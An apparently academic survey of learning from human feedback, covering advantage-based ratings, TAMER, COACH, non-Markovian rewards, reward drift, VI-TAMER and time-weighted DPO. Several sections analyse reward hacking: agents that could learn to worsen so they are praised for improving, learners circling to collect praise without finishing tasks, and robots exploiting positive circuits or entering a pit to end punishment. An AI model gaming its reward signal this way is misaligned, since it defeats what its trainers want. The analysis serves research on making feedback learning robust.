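Suppose that a trainer does give pure advantages, and an agent treats them as rewards and learns values from them. Writing V^π for the value function of the policy π that the trainer has in mind as the agent's current behaviour, the Bellman equation gives

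A^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V^π(s′)] − V^π(s)

Here R is the reward that defines the task for the trainer, and the agent never sees this reward. The other two terms are the discounted difference of a potential, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with V^π as the potential Φ. The feedback is therefore the task reward plus potential-based shaping, so by the classical result on shaping, the best policies are the same as for R alone. That result doesn't normally cover feedback that replaces the task reward. Bahrpeyma explains that a guarantee about the original task is undefined in that case unless an explicit construction links the two rewards. The equation above provides that link.

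The wall robot illustrates the guarantee. It gets 1 for approaching the wall and 2 for pressing the button, and γ is 0.9. If the trainer is used to a robot that always waits when it is far away, V^π(far) is 0 and V^π(near) is 2. The trainer then rates approaching at 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 2.8 and both waiting and pressing at 0. The discounted return is 2.8 for approaching at once and 2.52 for waiting one step first. If the trainer is instead used to a robot that always approaches and presses, the trainer rates both of those actions at 0 and waiting at −0.28. The ratings differ, but in both cases waiting one step lowers the return by 0.28, as it does under the original task reward.

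Advantage feedback does not preserve the values of states. In any state, the advantage averages to zero over the actions that the policy chooses. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) use this in a proof in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*: if the agent keeps following the policy that the trainer is judging it against, its expected feedback at every later step is zero. The agent's value for every state is the sum of that expected feedback, so it is also zero. In general, the value of a policy μ under feedback based on π is V^μ(s) − V^π(s), which measures how much better the agent does than the trainer expects, not how well it does overall.

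As the robot goes from always waiting to always approaching, the true value of far climbs from 0 to 2.8. The value it learns from feedback rises while its progress impresses the trainer, then sinks back to 0 as the trainer gets used to it. A robot that always approaches and one that always waits therefore both end up with state values of zero once the trainer is used to them. The trained robot can still choose well, because waiting has an action value of −0.28 and approaching has one of 0, but its state values would mislead anyone who used them to judge its progress.

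All of this assumes that π is fixed. Shaping doesn't change which policies are best because each potential cancels out. The feedback at one step adds γV^π(s′), and the feedback at the next step subtracts V^π(s′), which is discounted by γ. If the trainer's opinion of the agent changes between the two steps, these terms no longer cancel. The agent gains from the difference when the trainer's opinion falls, so it might learn to get worse in order to earn praise for improving. Bahrpeyma notes that versions of the guarantee exist for potentials that change over time, but they don't automatically cover this case because the trainer's feedback at each step uses only the current opinion.

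The shaping equation provides another test of the advantage model. The potentials cancel around any closed loop, so when γ is close to 1, the total feedback should roughly equal the task reward earned on the loop. If the dog walks most of the way to the house, then turns into the garden and returns to its starting point, it has achieved nothing and broken a rule, so the total should not be positive. The total averaged +1.20 for people who rated single steps by different dogs, +0.67 for those whose dog had behaved perfectly for two days, and +0.19 after seven perfect days. The last figure was not significantly different from zero.

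These are different groups of people, but the trend suggests that feedback gets closer to the advantage model as trainers get used to a good dog. Before that happens, a value learner can gain reward by walking in circles. Ho and colleagues confirmed this in three further experiments, each with 180 people, in which the learner actually responded to feedback. All the algorithms learned to stay on the path, but the reward-maximising ones tended to collect praise along it without entering the house. Algorithms that treated feedback as evidence of what the trainer wanted usually finished the task. Trainers did not lower their rewards for correct steps any further when the learner was exploiting those rewards. A trainer who gave pure advantages would have stopped praising those steps once the dog took them reliably.

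### Mixing ratings from different policies

A reward model stores ratings from all of training, and the trainer may have given some of them when the agent behaved very differently. Suppose the dog starts out always walking through the green. One day it tries the detour and gets +1. Later it finds the short route, which also earns praise at first, but the praise shrinks to 0 once the dog always goes that way. The model now has +1 for the detour and 0 for the short route, so a dog that follows the model will go back to the detour.

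Each rating was correct when the trainer gave it. The error comes from comparing a rating that means "1 better than the green route" with one that means "no better than the short route". If the trainer had rated both routes against the same behaviour, the short route would have scored 1 higher, regardless of which behaviour that was.

Giving more weight to recent feedback, which Knox and Stone favoured for trainers whose rules change, doesn't help here. The dog keeps taking the short route, so the model quickly learns the new rating of 0. The dog has stopped taking the detour, so no new rating corrects the detour's old +1. Averaging all the ratings equally only delays the problem, because a single +1 followed by 99 zeros averages 0.01.

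The error grows in the discounted sum over future runs. If the dog faces the same choice on every run forever and γ is 0.9, a planner using the stored model will value the detour at 10 and the short route at 0. The correct values are 10 and 20. The error also carries over to the value of any earlier state from which the dog can reach this choice.

The result also depends on how the program treats silence. Under the advantage model, a trainer has nothing to add once the dog has mastered the route, so a trainer with two keys probably presses neither. A program that records silence as zero will make the mistake above. TAMER skips silent steps, so its estimate for the short route would stay near the last reward the trainer gave. If that reward was a full +1, the two routes tie. If the trainer tapered the reward to 0.2 before stopping, the detour scores higher again. TAMER loses this protection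 when the trainer must answer on a slider after every step.

If the program knew the value of the dog's policy at the time of each rating, it could add that value back. The detour got +1 when the policy was worth 0, so the detour is worth 1. The short route got 0 when the policy was worth 2, so the short route is worth 2. But that value is usually what the program is trying to learn. Even a system designed for this kind of feedback can have this problem if it learns from past experience, as the agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) does. The theory behind that agent's update calls for random sampling, but the agent always takes the most probable action under its current policy because trainers find it hard to judge an agent whose behaviour they can't read.

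Real trainers may not cause a full reversal, since they still give some praise for correct actions. In the formula with weight w, the detour receives 2w − 1 while the dog is bad, and the short route receives 1 − w once the dog is perfect, so the stored ratings are in the wrong order only if w is above two thirds. It is unclear from the measurements whether w is that high. On a common scale, the right steps of a perfect dog received about 0.43, and the detour of a formerly bad dog received 0.20 on average but 0.48 at the median. So the average trainer would leave the ratings in the right order, though closer together than they should be, while a typical trainer of a bad dog might reverse them. This comparison is rough because it uses two different tasks. An experiment that followed the same trainers from a bad dog to a perfect one would be far more informative.

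### The robot that stopped staying still

MacGlashan and colleagues produced a related failure on a TurtleBot, a small camera-equipped wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever a pink ball was in view and drive forward when only a cylinder was. Using TAMER, they first trained it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession while the ball was in view, which the software added up into one large reward. They then trained it to drive forward when only the cylinder was in view. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it one more reward for staying, it drove forward.

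TAMER treats each reward as an example of the number its model should predict. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model predicts 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward when both objects are in view. If the trainer rewards staying with a 1 and the model corrects 60 percent of the error, the prediction for staying falls to 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6, which is below the 3 for driving forward. The trainer meant "yes, keep doing that", but the reward made TAMER rate driving forward higher. MacGlashan and colleagues' own algorithm, COACH, doesn't have this problem because any praise makes it more likely to repeat the action.

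During ordinary training, TAMER also tended to forget earlier lessons when it learned new ones, so the trainer had to repeat them. When the robot had to travel back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, the training for the cylinder damaged what it had learned about the ball, and the robot drifted off course. TAMER learned three of the five tasks, while COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes.

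These were demonstrations with a single trainer, who co-wrote the paper and deliberately used diminishing returns. The researchers built the ball-and-cylinder case to make TAMER fail, and it fails for a slightly different reason than in the dog case. The dog's model goes wrong because an old rating of a worse action is never updated, whereas the robot's goes wrong because a new rating of the right action is too small. The effect would have been the same if the robot's last reward had been small because the trainer was tired of pressing the button, rather than because the robot's behaviour had improved.

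## Feedback that depends on history the state leaves out

A trainer can compare a dog's behaviour with what it usually does only after watching it for several runs. Many ratings depend on less history. A trainer's late keystroke depends on what the agent did half a second earlier, and praise for opening a chest may depend only on whether the agent fetched the right key. To predict such ratings, a program needs to know how far back the relevant event can be and how much to remember about it.

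### Late key presses

Reaction delay is the easiest kind of history dependence to correct for, because the trainer may still be judging a single action in a single state. The rating arrives after the agent has moved on. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, during which their TurtleBot would have taken 6 to 24 further actions.

When TAMER spreads a reward over recent steps, Knox and Stone set the shares with a probability density f for the delay. If a step took place between t₁ and t₂ seconds before the press, its credit is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it:

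credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from t₁ to t₂

The steps' credits add up to 1. Knox and Stone used this method in Mountain Car, a game in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills until it is fast enough to get out. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and f was uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. Suppose a press arrives just as a step ends.

| When the step took place | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 second window | Credit |
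|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s before the press | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s before | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s before | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s before | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The program then blends the four steps in these proportions, predicts a reward for the blend, and corrects the model by a fraction of the error. With a separate entry in the model for each step, all starting at 0, and a fraction of 0.2, a press of +1 raises the four entries by 0, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.075.

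The trainer meant at most one of these steps, so the others get credit by mistake. This does little harm if the neighbouring steps vary from one press to the next, because the action the trainer likes will get credit more consistently than the rest. But if the agent always takes the same two actions in quick succession, the program can't determine which of them earned the praise.

Choosing the density is partly guesswork. Knox and colleagues proposed a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail, because it resembles the reaction times that William Hockley measured in 1984 when people searched a display and pressed a button. They also suggested timing each trainer on a similar search task and adjusting the curve to fit. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) still uses a gamma curve, for feedback from the trainer's voice. *Deep TAMER* (2017) uses a uniform density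 from 0.2 to 4 seconds, a window nearly ten times as wide as the one for Mountain Car.

COACH shifts feedback back by a fixed number of steps instead of using a density. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* reports that a shift of 0.2 seconds suited the original COACH trainers, but trainers in its own experiments, which used a different task, needed just over a second. That delay is long for a reflex, so it probably includes the time trainers take to decide.

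In all of these systems, the only history needed is a short list of recent steps. Once the program credits the right step, the delay no longer matters.

### Rewards for what the agent is about to do

These methods assign credit only to the past, but trainers also reward actions they hope to see next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Participants used a mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The learning algorithm ignored these clicks, which the researchers collected only to find out what people meant.

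The researchers told participants that their messages were feedback and could not be used to tell the robot what to do, but many tried to direct it anyway. For eight people, fewer than half of the object-specific rewards concerned the object that the robot had used last. The researchers also looked at moments when the robot faced the shelf and an empty bowl or tray sat on it. They argue that a reward for the bowl or tray at such a moment can only mean "use this next", and 15 of the 18 participants gave one.

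Knox and colleagues describe these as objects the robot had never handled. The published measure is slightly less strict, since it would also count an empty bowl the robot had picked up and put back. But many participants said in interviews that they had used object rewards to point out what the robot should use next, so the interpretation is probably right.

Predicting a reward of this kind may take no history, because it depends on the current state and on what the trainer wants to happen next. But an ordinary learner attaches the reward to the previous action. Suppose the robot has just put the eggs back on the shelf, and the trainer rewards the bowl to suggest picking it up. The learner will then assign a higher value to putting the eggs back. A better delay density won't help, because the action the trainer has in mind hasn't happened yet.

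In other cases the trainer has to guess from the agent's earlier behaviour what it intends to do. Knox and colleagues give the example of a dog staring at a cupcake. The owner shouts "No!" because she expects the dog to eat it, not because she objects to the staring. Knox and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide credit between past and future actions, and thought that cues from the trainer might be needed. A click on an object could be one such cue.

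Feedback does not always fade during training. In the kitchen study, participants gave *more* rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, apparently because they realised that their feedback was working. Many also stopped using object-specific rewards, which had no special effect. Both changes depend on what the trainer has worked out about the learner, so a program would need a record of much of the session to predict them.

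About 70 percent of the rewards were positive, and most participants already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or felt that it ignored punishment. Guidance may also partly explain this, since pointing at the right object is naturally a positive message.

### Contrast and ratings of whole clips

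A trainer may rate a decent action higher when it follows a blunder, so a program has to remember how good the previous action was to predict the rating. For example, suppose the trainer rates each action at its quality minus half the quality of the previous action. An action of quality 1 gets 0.5 after another action of quality 1, but 1.5 after a blunder of quality −1.

This kind of contrast does little harm to a learner that adds up its rewards. Each action's quality q counts in full in the current reward, and half of it is subtracted from the next reward, which is discounted by γ. With γ = 0.9, every action therefore contributes 0.55q to the return, so the best policy stays the same. A memoryless reward model can still go wrong if the agent tried one action mostly after bad moves and another mostly after good ones, because the first action's ratings will be too high and the second's too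 low.

The history can be longer when a person gives one rating to a whole stretch of behaviour, such as a video clip. Reward models usually treat this rating as the sum of a separate reward for each step. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) questions this assumption, citing psychological research on the *peak-end rule*, according to which people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its ending.

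Suppose a rater scores each clip by averaging the quality of its best step and its last step. A clip consisting of one step of quality 2 gets a rating of 2, and so does a clip consisting of two such steps. For the ratings to be sums of per-step rewards, the step would have to be worth 2 the first time and nothing the second. A program can still predict these ratings without storing the whole clip, by tracking only the quality of the best step so far and of the latest step.

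If a program learns such a bias, someone has to decide whether the agent should exploit it, a question that Early and colleagues raise but leave open. For example, a holiday planner that maximises star ratings might spend most of the budget on one spectacular day and a pleasant last evening.

### Facts the agent doesn't record

Sometimes the trainer's judgement is consistent, but the agent's state omits a fact that the judgement depends on. Early and colleagues built several tasks like this, using programmed rules instead of human raters. In the Key task, an agent moves around a square and observes only its own position. Each step in a treasure zone earns a reward of 1, but only if the agent has already collected a key from another zone. The agent's position and whether it has the key are enough to predict the reward. But episodes last 100 steps and the agent may have collected the key long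 before, so a model that looked only at the last ten steps would often miss the pickup.

The other tasks require slightly different kinds of memory. In Charger, the treasure is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone, so the model has to store a number. In Timer, the treasure gives a reward of −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 per step after that, so the model has to count steps. The count restarts with every episode, which makes it much easier to learn from than a trainer's gradual fatigue over one session.

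On the Key task, a memoryless reward model predicted the total reward of an episode with a mean squared error of 7.8, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for models with memory. Agents that couldn't observe whether they had the key performed poorly even when they received the true rewards, because where they should go next depends on whether they have it.

Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, find such gaps in a log by looking for *reward conflicts*, where the same state, action and next state appear twice with different rewards. Their program then searches for the smallest memory that removes every conflict, starting with two memory states and adding more only if needed. For example, when a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee to an office, the program has to discover that the reward depends on whether the robot has fetched the coffee.

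Human feedback would contain many conflicts, but many of them would come from the trainer's fatigue or slips of the finger, not from information missing from the state. A program that tried to explain every conflict by adding memory of past events would add some memory only to fit typing errors.

### A trainer who likes variety

A simple fixed rule for giving feedback can mislead a memoryless model. In an invented example, an agent has two actions, A and B, and its state never changes. The trainer gives +1 when the action differs from the previous one and an explicit rating of 0 when it doesn't. A model needs to remember only the previous action to predict the rating.

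Suppose the agent picks A with probability p each time, regardless of what it did before. A earns +1 only when the previous action was B, which happens with probability 1 − p, and B earns +1 with probability p. A model that averages the ratings therefore learns

Ĥ(A) = 1 − p and Ĥ(B) = p

If the agent chooses evenly, both estimates are 0.5. If it starts choosing A 90 percent of the time, the estimate for A falls to 0.1 and the estimate for B rises to 0.9. The trainer seems to like A less, although the rule has not changed. The log also resembles policy-dependent feedback, because praise for an action shrinks as the agent adopts it. Sorting the ratings by the previous action would reveal the difference, because A after B always earns +1 under this rule, however often the agent chooses A.

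A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the higher estimate, keeps switching but never learns to alternate. Each +1 raises the estimate for the action that earned it, so the agent repeats that action and gets 0. It can't earn praise twice in a row. Suppose the estimates start at 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, the last action was A, and the model corrects half of each error. The agent then settles into three Bs, three As, three Bs and so on, and earns praise on one step in three. (If the program skipped ratings of 0, as TAMER does, the agent would choose A forever and earn nothing.)

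We compare policies by their discounted return, setting γ to 0.9 and assuming the action before the start was equally likely to be A or B.

| Policy | Chance of praise at each step | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 on the first step, then 0 | 0.5 |
| Choose at random, A and B equally likely | 0.5 | 5 |
| Take whichever action it didn't take last time | 1 | 10 |

An agent without memory does best by choosing at random. If it picks A with probability p, it changes its action with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. Both actions then have a value of 0.5 in the model, which gives no indication that a policy worth twice as much exists. Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, would also learn just one value for each of the two actions, and Hyde and Santos point out that its convergence guarantee assumes Markov rewards. Adding the previous action to the state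 makes the reward Markov.

### What no memoryless reward can specify

Some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward function, so the problem in the last example may not be that the model learned the wrong rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that such tasks exist under several definitions of a task, including one where a task is a set of acceptable policies that must all be better than every other policy.

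Their main counterexample is a close relative of the alternation rule. An agent chooses A or B in one state, s₀, and then chooses again in another state, s₁. The designer accepts either order, AB or BA, and rejects AA and BB. With a Markov reward R, the returns over these two steps are

AB: R(s₀, A) + γR(s₁, B)

BA: R(s₀, B) + γR(s₁, A)

AA: R(s₀, A) + γR(s₁, A)

BB: R(s₀, B) + γR(s₁, B)

The returns of AB and BA have the same sum as the returns of AA and BB, because both sums contain the same four terms. AB and BA therefore cannot each beat both AA and BB. Abel and colleagues show that choosing a different γ or changing the state transitions doesn't make this possible.

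A designer who wanted only AB could reward A in s₀ and B in s₁. The difficulty is in accepting both AB and BA while rejecting the mixtures. The task "always move in the same direction" poses the same difficulty on a grid where the state is the agent's position. A reward for moving left makes "always left" the best policy, but no Markov reward makes all four constant directions better than every other policy.

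*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a general rule that explains this. A Markov reward determines a set of best actions in each state, and any policy that sticks to those actions is optimal. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal, then a zigzag of left and up must be optimal too. The rule also means that no Markov reward can make a random policy, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, the only optimal one. In the alternation example, choosing evenly at random is the best memoryless policy under the trainer's actual rule, but no Markov reward could make it the only optimal policy.

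Adding a little memory to the reward solves the AB-or-BA problem. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a *reward machine* can express this preference. A reward machine is a small automaton that changes state as events occur and gives rewards that depend on its current state. Here it would only have to store the first choice.

To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and tested whether a Markov reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. People don't choose what to teach at random, so these shares don't show how often a human trainer would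 run into the problem.

Human trainers can also express more than a Markov reward can, because they remember what they have seen. For example, a trainer can praise the agent for choosing B after A, or A after B. The memoryless model loses this information when it averages the ratings. If any direction on the grid is acceptable, the trainer can avoid the problem by rewarding only one. But this doesn't work for the trainer who likes variety, because the agent's state never changes and an agent without memory can't alternate.

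## How far value estimates fall behind a changing reward

Remembering the previous action is enough to handle a trainer who rewards variety, but it doesn't help with a trainer who gets stricter over the session. The agent then has to learn a value that keeps changing, so its estimate is always a little out of date. The *tracking error* is the gap between this estimate and the fixed-reward value, which is what the state would be worth if the current reward rule stayed fixed. This error grows rapidly as the discount factor approaches 1.

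### A steady decline in one state

In an invented example, an agent has one state and one action, which always returns it to that state. The reward r starts at 1 and falls by c after every update. The agent updates its value estimate V once per step, using the TD rule with step size α.

The fixed-reward value is F = r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ), so every fall of c in the reward lowers F by c/(1 − γ). Let e = V − F be the tracking error. The TD rule adds α[r + γV − V] to the estimate. Since r = (1 − γ)F, this equals −α(1 − γ)e, so each update removes a fraction α(1 − γ) of the error. Then the reward falls and the error grows again:

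e′ = [1 − α(1 − γ)]e + c/(1 − γ)

The error settles when each update removes exactly as much as the falling reward adds, which happens at

e = c / (α(1 − γ)²)

With c = 0.001 and α = 0.1, this gives:

| Discount factor | Fixed-reward value at r = 1 | Error once it settles | Updates to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.0 | 69 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 693 |

A change in reward changes the value by 1/(1 − γ) times as much, because it affects all the later rewards too. The agent's correction is also slower by the same factor, because it moves the estimate towards a target that contains the old estimate. The estimate is about 10 updates out of date at γ = 0 and 100 at γ = 0.9.

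At γ = 0.99, the reward reaches zero before the error has settled. After 1,000 updates, the state's value under the current reward rule is zero, but the estimate is still about 63.

If the reward rises instead, the estimate is too low by the same amount. An equal error in every state wouldn't matter much in a continuing task, because it wouldn't change which action looks best. But agents visit some states far more often than others, and rarely visited states keep older values. Those states look too attractive when the reward is falling and not attractive enough when it is rising.

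### If the decline continues

The fixed-reward value is not a forecast. If the reward goes on falling by c per step, the return will be

r + γ(r − c) + γ²(r − 2c) + … = r/(1 − γ) − γc/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.001, the return if the decline continues is 0.09 below the fixed-reward value. After 500 updates, the reward is 0.5 and the fixed-reward value is 5. The agent's estimate is 5.99, but its actual return will be 4.91 if the decline continues.

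The right target is 5 if the trainer has now reached their final standard and 4.91 if they will keep getting stricter. The tracking error is 1/(αγ) times as large as this difference, or about 11 times in this example, so catching up with past changes is more urgent than predicting the trainer's next one.

### Why not just learn faster?

A larger step size reduces the lag but makes the estimate follow random variation in the ratings. Suppose each rating differs from the trainer's current standard by independent noise with a standard deviation of s. The noise then gives the estimate a variance of

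αs² / ((1 − γ)(2 − α(1 − γ)))

With γ = 0.9, c = 0.001 and s = 0.5, the two sources of error combine as follows.

| Step size | Lag | Random error (standard deviation) | Typical total error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 2.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

A step size of about 0.25 is best in this case, but choosing it requires knowing how fast the trainer is changing. Even a step size of 1 leaves some lag, because the target still contains the old estimate.

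An agent that knows how its actions change the state can instead learn a reward model from the ratings and recalculate all its values whenever the model changes. With a step size of 0.1, the reward model in the example is 0.01 too high. After a complete recalculation, the value is 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 too high, compared with 1.0 for the TD learner. The agent still learns the reward slowly, but it doesn't have to wait for the value to catch up with the reward model.

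### VI-TAMER

VI-TAMER, Knox and Stone's far-sighted version of TAMER, works this way. It runs TAMER's reward model alongside value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly applies

V(s) ← maxₐ [ Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

to every state. Their grid world had only 30 states, so the program could go through all of them about 40 times during each 0.8-second step. Knox and Stone report that the agent's behaviour lagged behind changes in the reward model by a few steps at most. The one-state example agrees: at γ = 0.99, 40 updates per step leave the value about two steps behind.

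The trainers were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. They taught a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible, pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. The shortest route took 19 moves. Knox and Stone randomly assigned each trainer a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1.

In the first experiment the task was *episodic*, meaning that reaching the water ended the episode and no later reward counted towards its return. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained. The robots did worse as the discount factor, γ, rose. Significantly fewer reached the water five times at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) and at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) than at γ = 0. The difference between γ = 0.7 and γ = 0 was not significant.

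Knox and Stone then made the task *continuing*, so reaching the water returned the robot to the start and later rewards counted. Training ran until the tenth visit to the water or 450 steps, but they measured success over the first five visits and 300 steps to compare it with the first experiment. With 107 trainers, the robots did about equally well at every discount factor below 1. Those with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, though no difference between the groups was significant at the usual level.

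The far-sighted robots had also learned more about the task. Knox and Stone tested the successfully trained robots from ten squares off the shortest route, and 18 of the 19 with γ = 0.99 found the water from all ten. When a new obstacle blocked the shortest route, nine of these 19 found a way round. Only two robots from all the other groups did, and both had a discount factor of at least 0.9. (The robots may have explored different squares during training, which could explain part of the difference on the first test.)

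### Positive circuits

The episodic robots failed because trainers tend to give more positive than negative reward, which is called *positivity bias*. In two earlier TAMER experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the 45 were teaching Tetris agents that couldn't clear ten lines a game.

Positivity bias can create a *positive circuit*, a loop that brings the agent back to the same state with a positive total reward. Suppose a robot can walk in a circle and earn an average of 0.5 per step, or go straight to the water and earn 1 for each of the 19 moves. The values are:

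| Discount factor | Circling forever | Reaching the water, episodic task | Reaching it repeatedly, continuing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 17.4 | 100 |

A far-sighted robot in the episodic task will circle, even though the trainer praises every step towards the water twice as much, because reaching the water ends the praise. A continuing task removes this penalty for reaching the water.

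Knox and Stone searched the 42 reward models from the episodic experiment for positive circuits and found at least one in 35 of them (83.3 percent). An overview in the article gives 86.6 percent, but the detailed results list seven exceptions, which fits 35. Half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward still created a positive circuit.

Some trainers adapted to their robots. At γ = 0, all trainers gave mostly positive reward, while at γ = 0.99 and above, most gave mostly negative reward. One trainer wrote that a robot with γ = 0.9 responded only to punishment. Constant punishment can work in an episodic task because the robot goes quickly to the water to end the punishment. But it is a poor general strategy. When Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water, the robot could end the punishment sooner by entering the pit.

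### Is it positivity or drift?

Positivity bias and a drifting reward both do more damage at high discount factors, so the results by discount factor don't show which one is responsible. Another of Knox and Stone's experiments separates the two. They froze 19 reward models from earlier Mountain Car sessions and trained a new agent on each for 4,000 episodes. The reward couldn't drift, yet all 19 agents ended up with the worst possible score at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99.

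These agents also collected more predicted reward than the myopic agents. Outdated values should make an agent collect less reward than it could, so the problem was the agents' objective. However, the trainers had taught myopic agents and might have given far-sighted ones different feedback.

The results from the continuing grid world are also evidence against drift as the main cause. The lag in the one-state example occurs in a continuing task, so a drifting reward should have hurt the far-sighted robots in the grid world too, but they did well. This doesn't show that drift is harmless, because the sessions were short, VI-TAMER replans almost immediately, and Knox and Stone didn't measure how much the trainers' standards changed.

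Most tasks have too many states to replan like this, so Knox and Stone also tried a version that updates mainly the states near the agent. At γ = 0.99, in the continuing task, the typical robot took 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for full VI-TAMER. They suspect positivity bias is again the cause. All values start at zero and most rewards are positive, so familiar squares soon look better than unfamiliar ones, and the robot stays near them. The unfamiliar squares are undervalued, like neglected states under a rising reward, even if the trainer's standard hasn't changed.

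Drift and positivity may also reinforce each other. Seven of nine of these partially updated robots in the episodic task, and four of 11 in the continuing task, completed an episode by the shortest route and later went back to longer ones (p = 0.09). Knox and Stone think that trainers may become more generous once the robot does well, which would make it more likely to follow positive circuits. They didn't test this, and 20 robots are too few to confirm it or rule it out.

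### Giving recent ratings more weight

VI-TAMER's reward model already favours recent ratings. It uses a step size of 0.2, so each new rating of an action in a given square reduces the influence of earlier ratings by a fifth. After ten more ratings of the same action in that square, a rating has about 11 percent of its original influence.

An old rating loses influence only when new ones replace it. If the robot hasn't visited a square for ten minutes, the square's old rating still counts almost fully.

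### Throwing away or relabelling old experience

Reward models cause another kind of drift, because their predictions change as they learn. The agent then sees a changing reward even if the trainer is perfectly consistent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's comparisons of clips lasting one or two seconds. Partly because of this drift, they chose *on-policy* methods, which learn only from the current policy's behaviour and so do not keep reusing experience with outdated rewards.

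Christiano and colleagues made two other choices that help. For the robots, they adjusted the bonus for random behaviour, because an agent that stops exploring too early may not notice that something else now earns more. They also rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread, which cancels any change that affects all rewards equally. Comparing equally long clips can't reveal whether a trainer's rewards are positive overall anyway, because adding the same amount to every step leaves the difference between two clips unchanged.

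On-policy learning needs a lot of new experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead stores the agent's experience in a *replay buffer* and reuses it. When the reward is changing, this would normally put value estimates further behind than a small step size does. Suppose the buffer holds the last 1,000 rewards and the reward falls by 0.001 per step. The average stored reward is then about 0.5 too high, and at γ = 0.9 the value is about 5 too high.

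PEBBLE avoids this by recalculating every stored reward whenever the reward model changes. In an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot, this relabelling significantly improved learning. But the teacher in that experiment was a program with a fixed reward function, so the result shows that relabelling helps when the reward model changes but doesn't show whether it helps when the teacher's reward function changes.

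Relabelling updates the model's predictions, but the model still trains on every comparison the trainer has made. PEBBLE never removes comparisons from its dataset. In their Atari experiments, by contrast, Christiano and colleagues kept only the last 3,000 so that new ones would carry enough weight. If a trainer prefers A to B 100 times, then changes their mind and prefers B 25 times, a model fitted to all 125 comparisons will give A an 80 percent chance of being preferred. Relabelling then applies this outdated preference to the whole buffer, including experience from after the trainer changed their mind.

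### Giving old comparisons less weight

One solution is to reduce the weight of old comparisons when training the model. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their loss function is

loss = −Σ λ^(T − tᵢ − 1) log σ( r(aᵢ) − r(aᵢ′) )

Here someone preferred answer aᵢ to answer aᵢ′ at time tᵢ, and T is the present. The function σ turns the difference in reward into a probability, and in DPO the language model itself determines r. The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and as it approaches 1 the loss becomes ordinary DPO. (Son and colleagues write γ for λ, but it has nothing to do with discounting future rewards.)

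Suppose the 125 comparisons in the example took place one per time step. With λ = 0.98, the model still ranks A higher and gives B only a 43 percent chance. With λ = 0.95, B's chance rises to 72 percent, but the 125 comparisons together count for only as much as 20 new ones. Choosing λ involves the same compromise as choosing a step size, because the model can follow changes faster only by relying on less data.

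Son and colleagues created preference drift artificially, for example by switching the reward model that supplied the labels, either suddenly or gradually. Their method did significantly better than ordinary DPO when preferences changed and matched it when they didn't. The method requires a timestamp for each comparison, and the experiments don't show how fast real preferences change.

Applying a single weight to all old comparisons also discounts preferences that haven't changed. Someone who used to like short answers and now likes long ones still wants the facts to be right. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) try to discount only what has changed. Their system chooses which of several language models' responses to show a user, and it tracks its certainty about different features of a response. When a prediction is further off than usual for that user, the system lowers its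 certainty about the features involved and explores alternatives, but keeps its certainty about other features the same.

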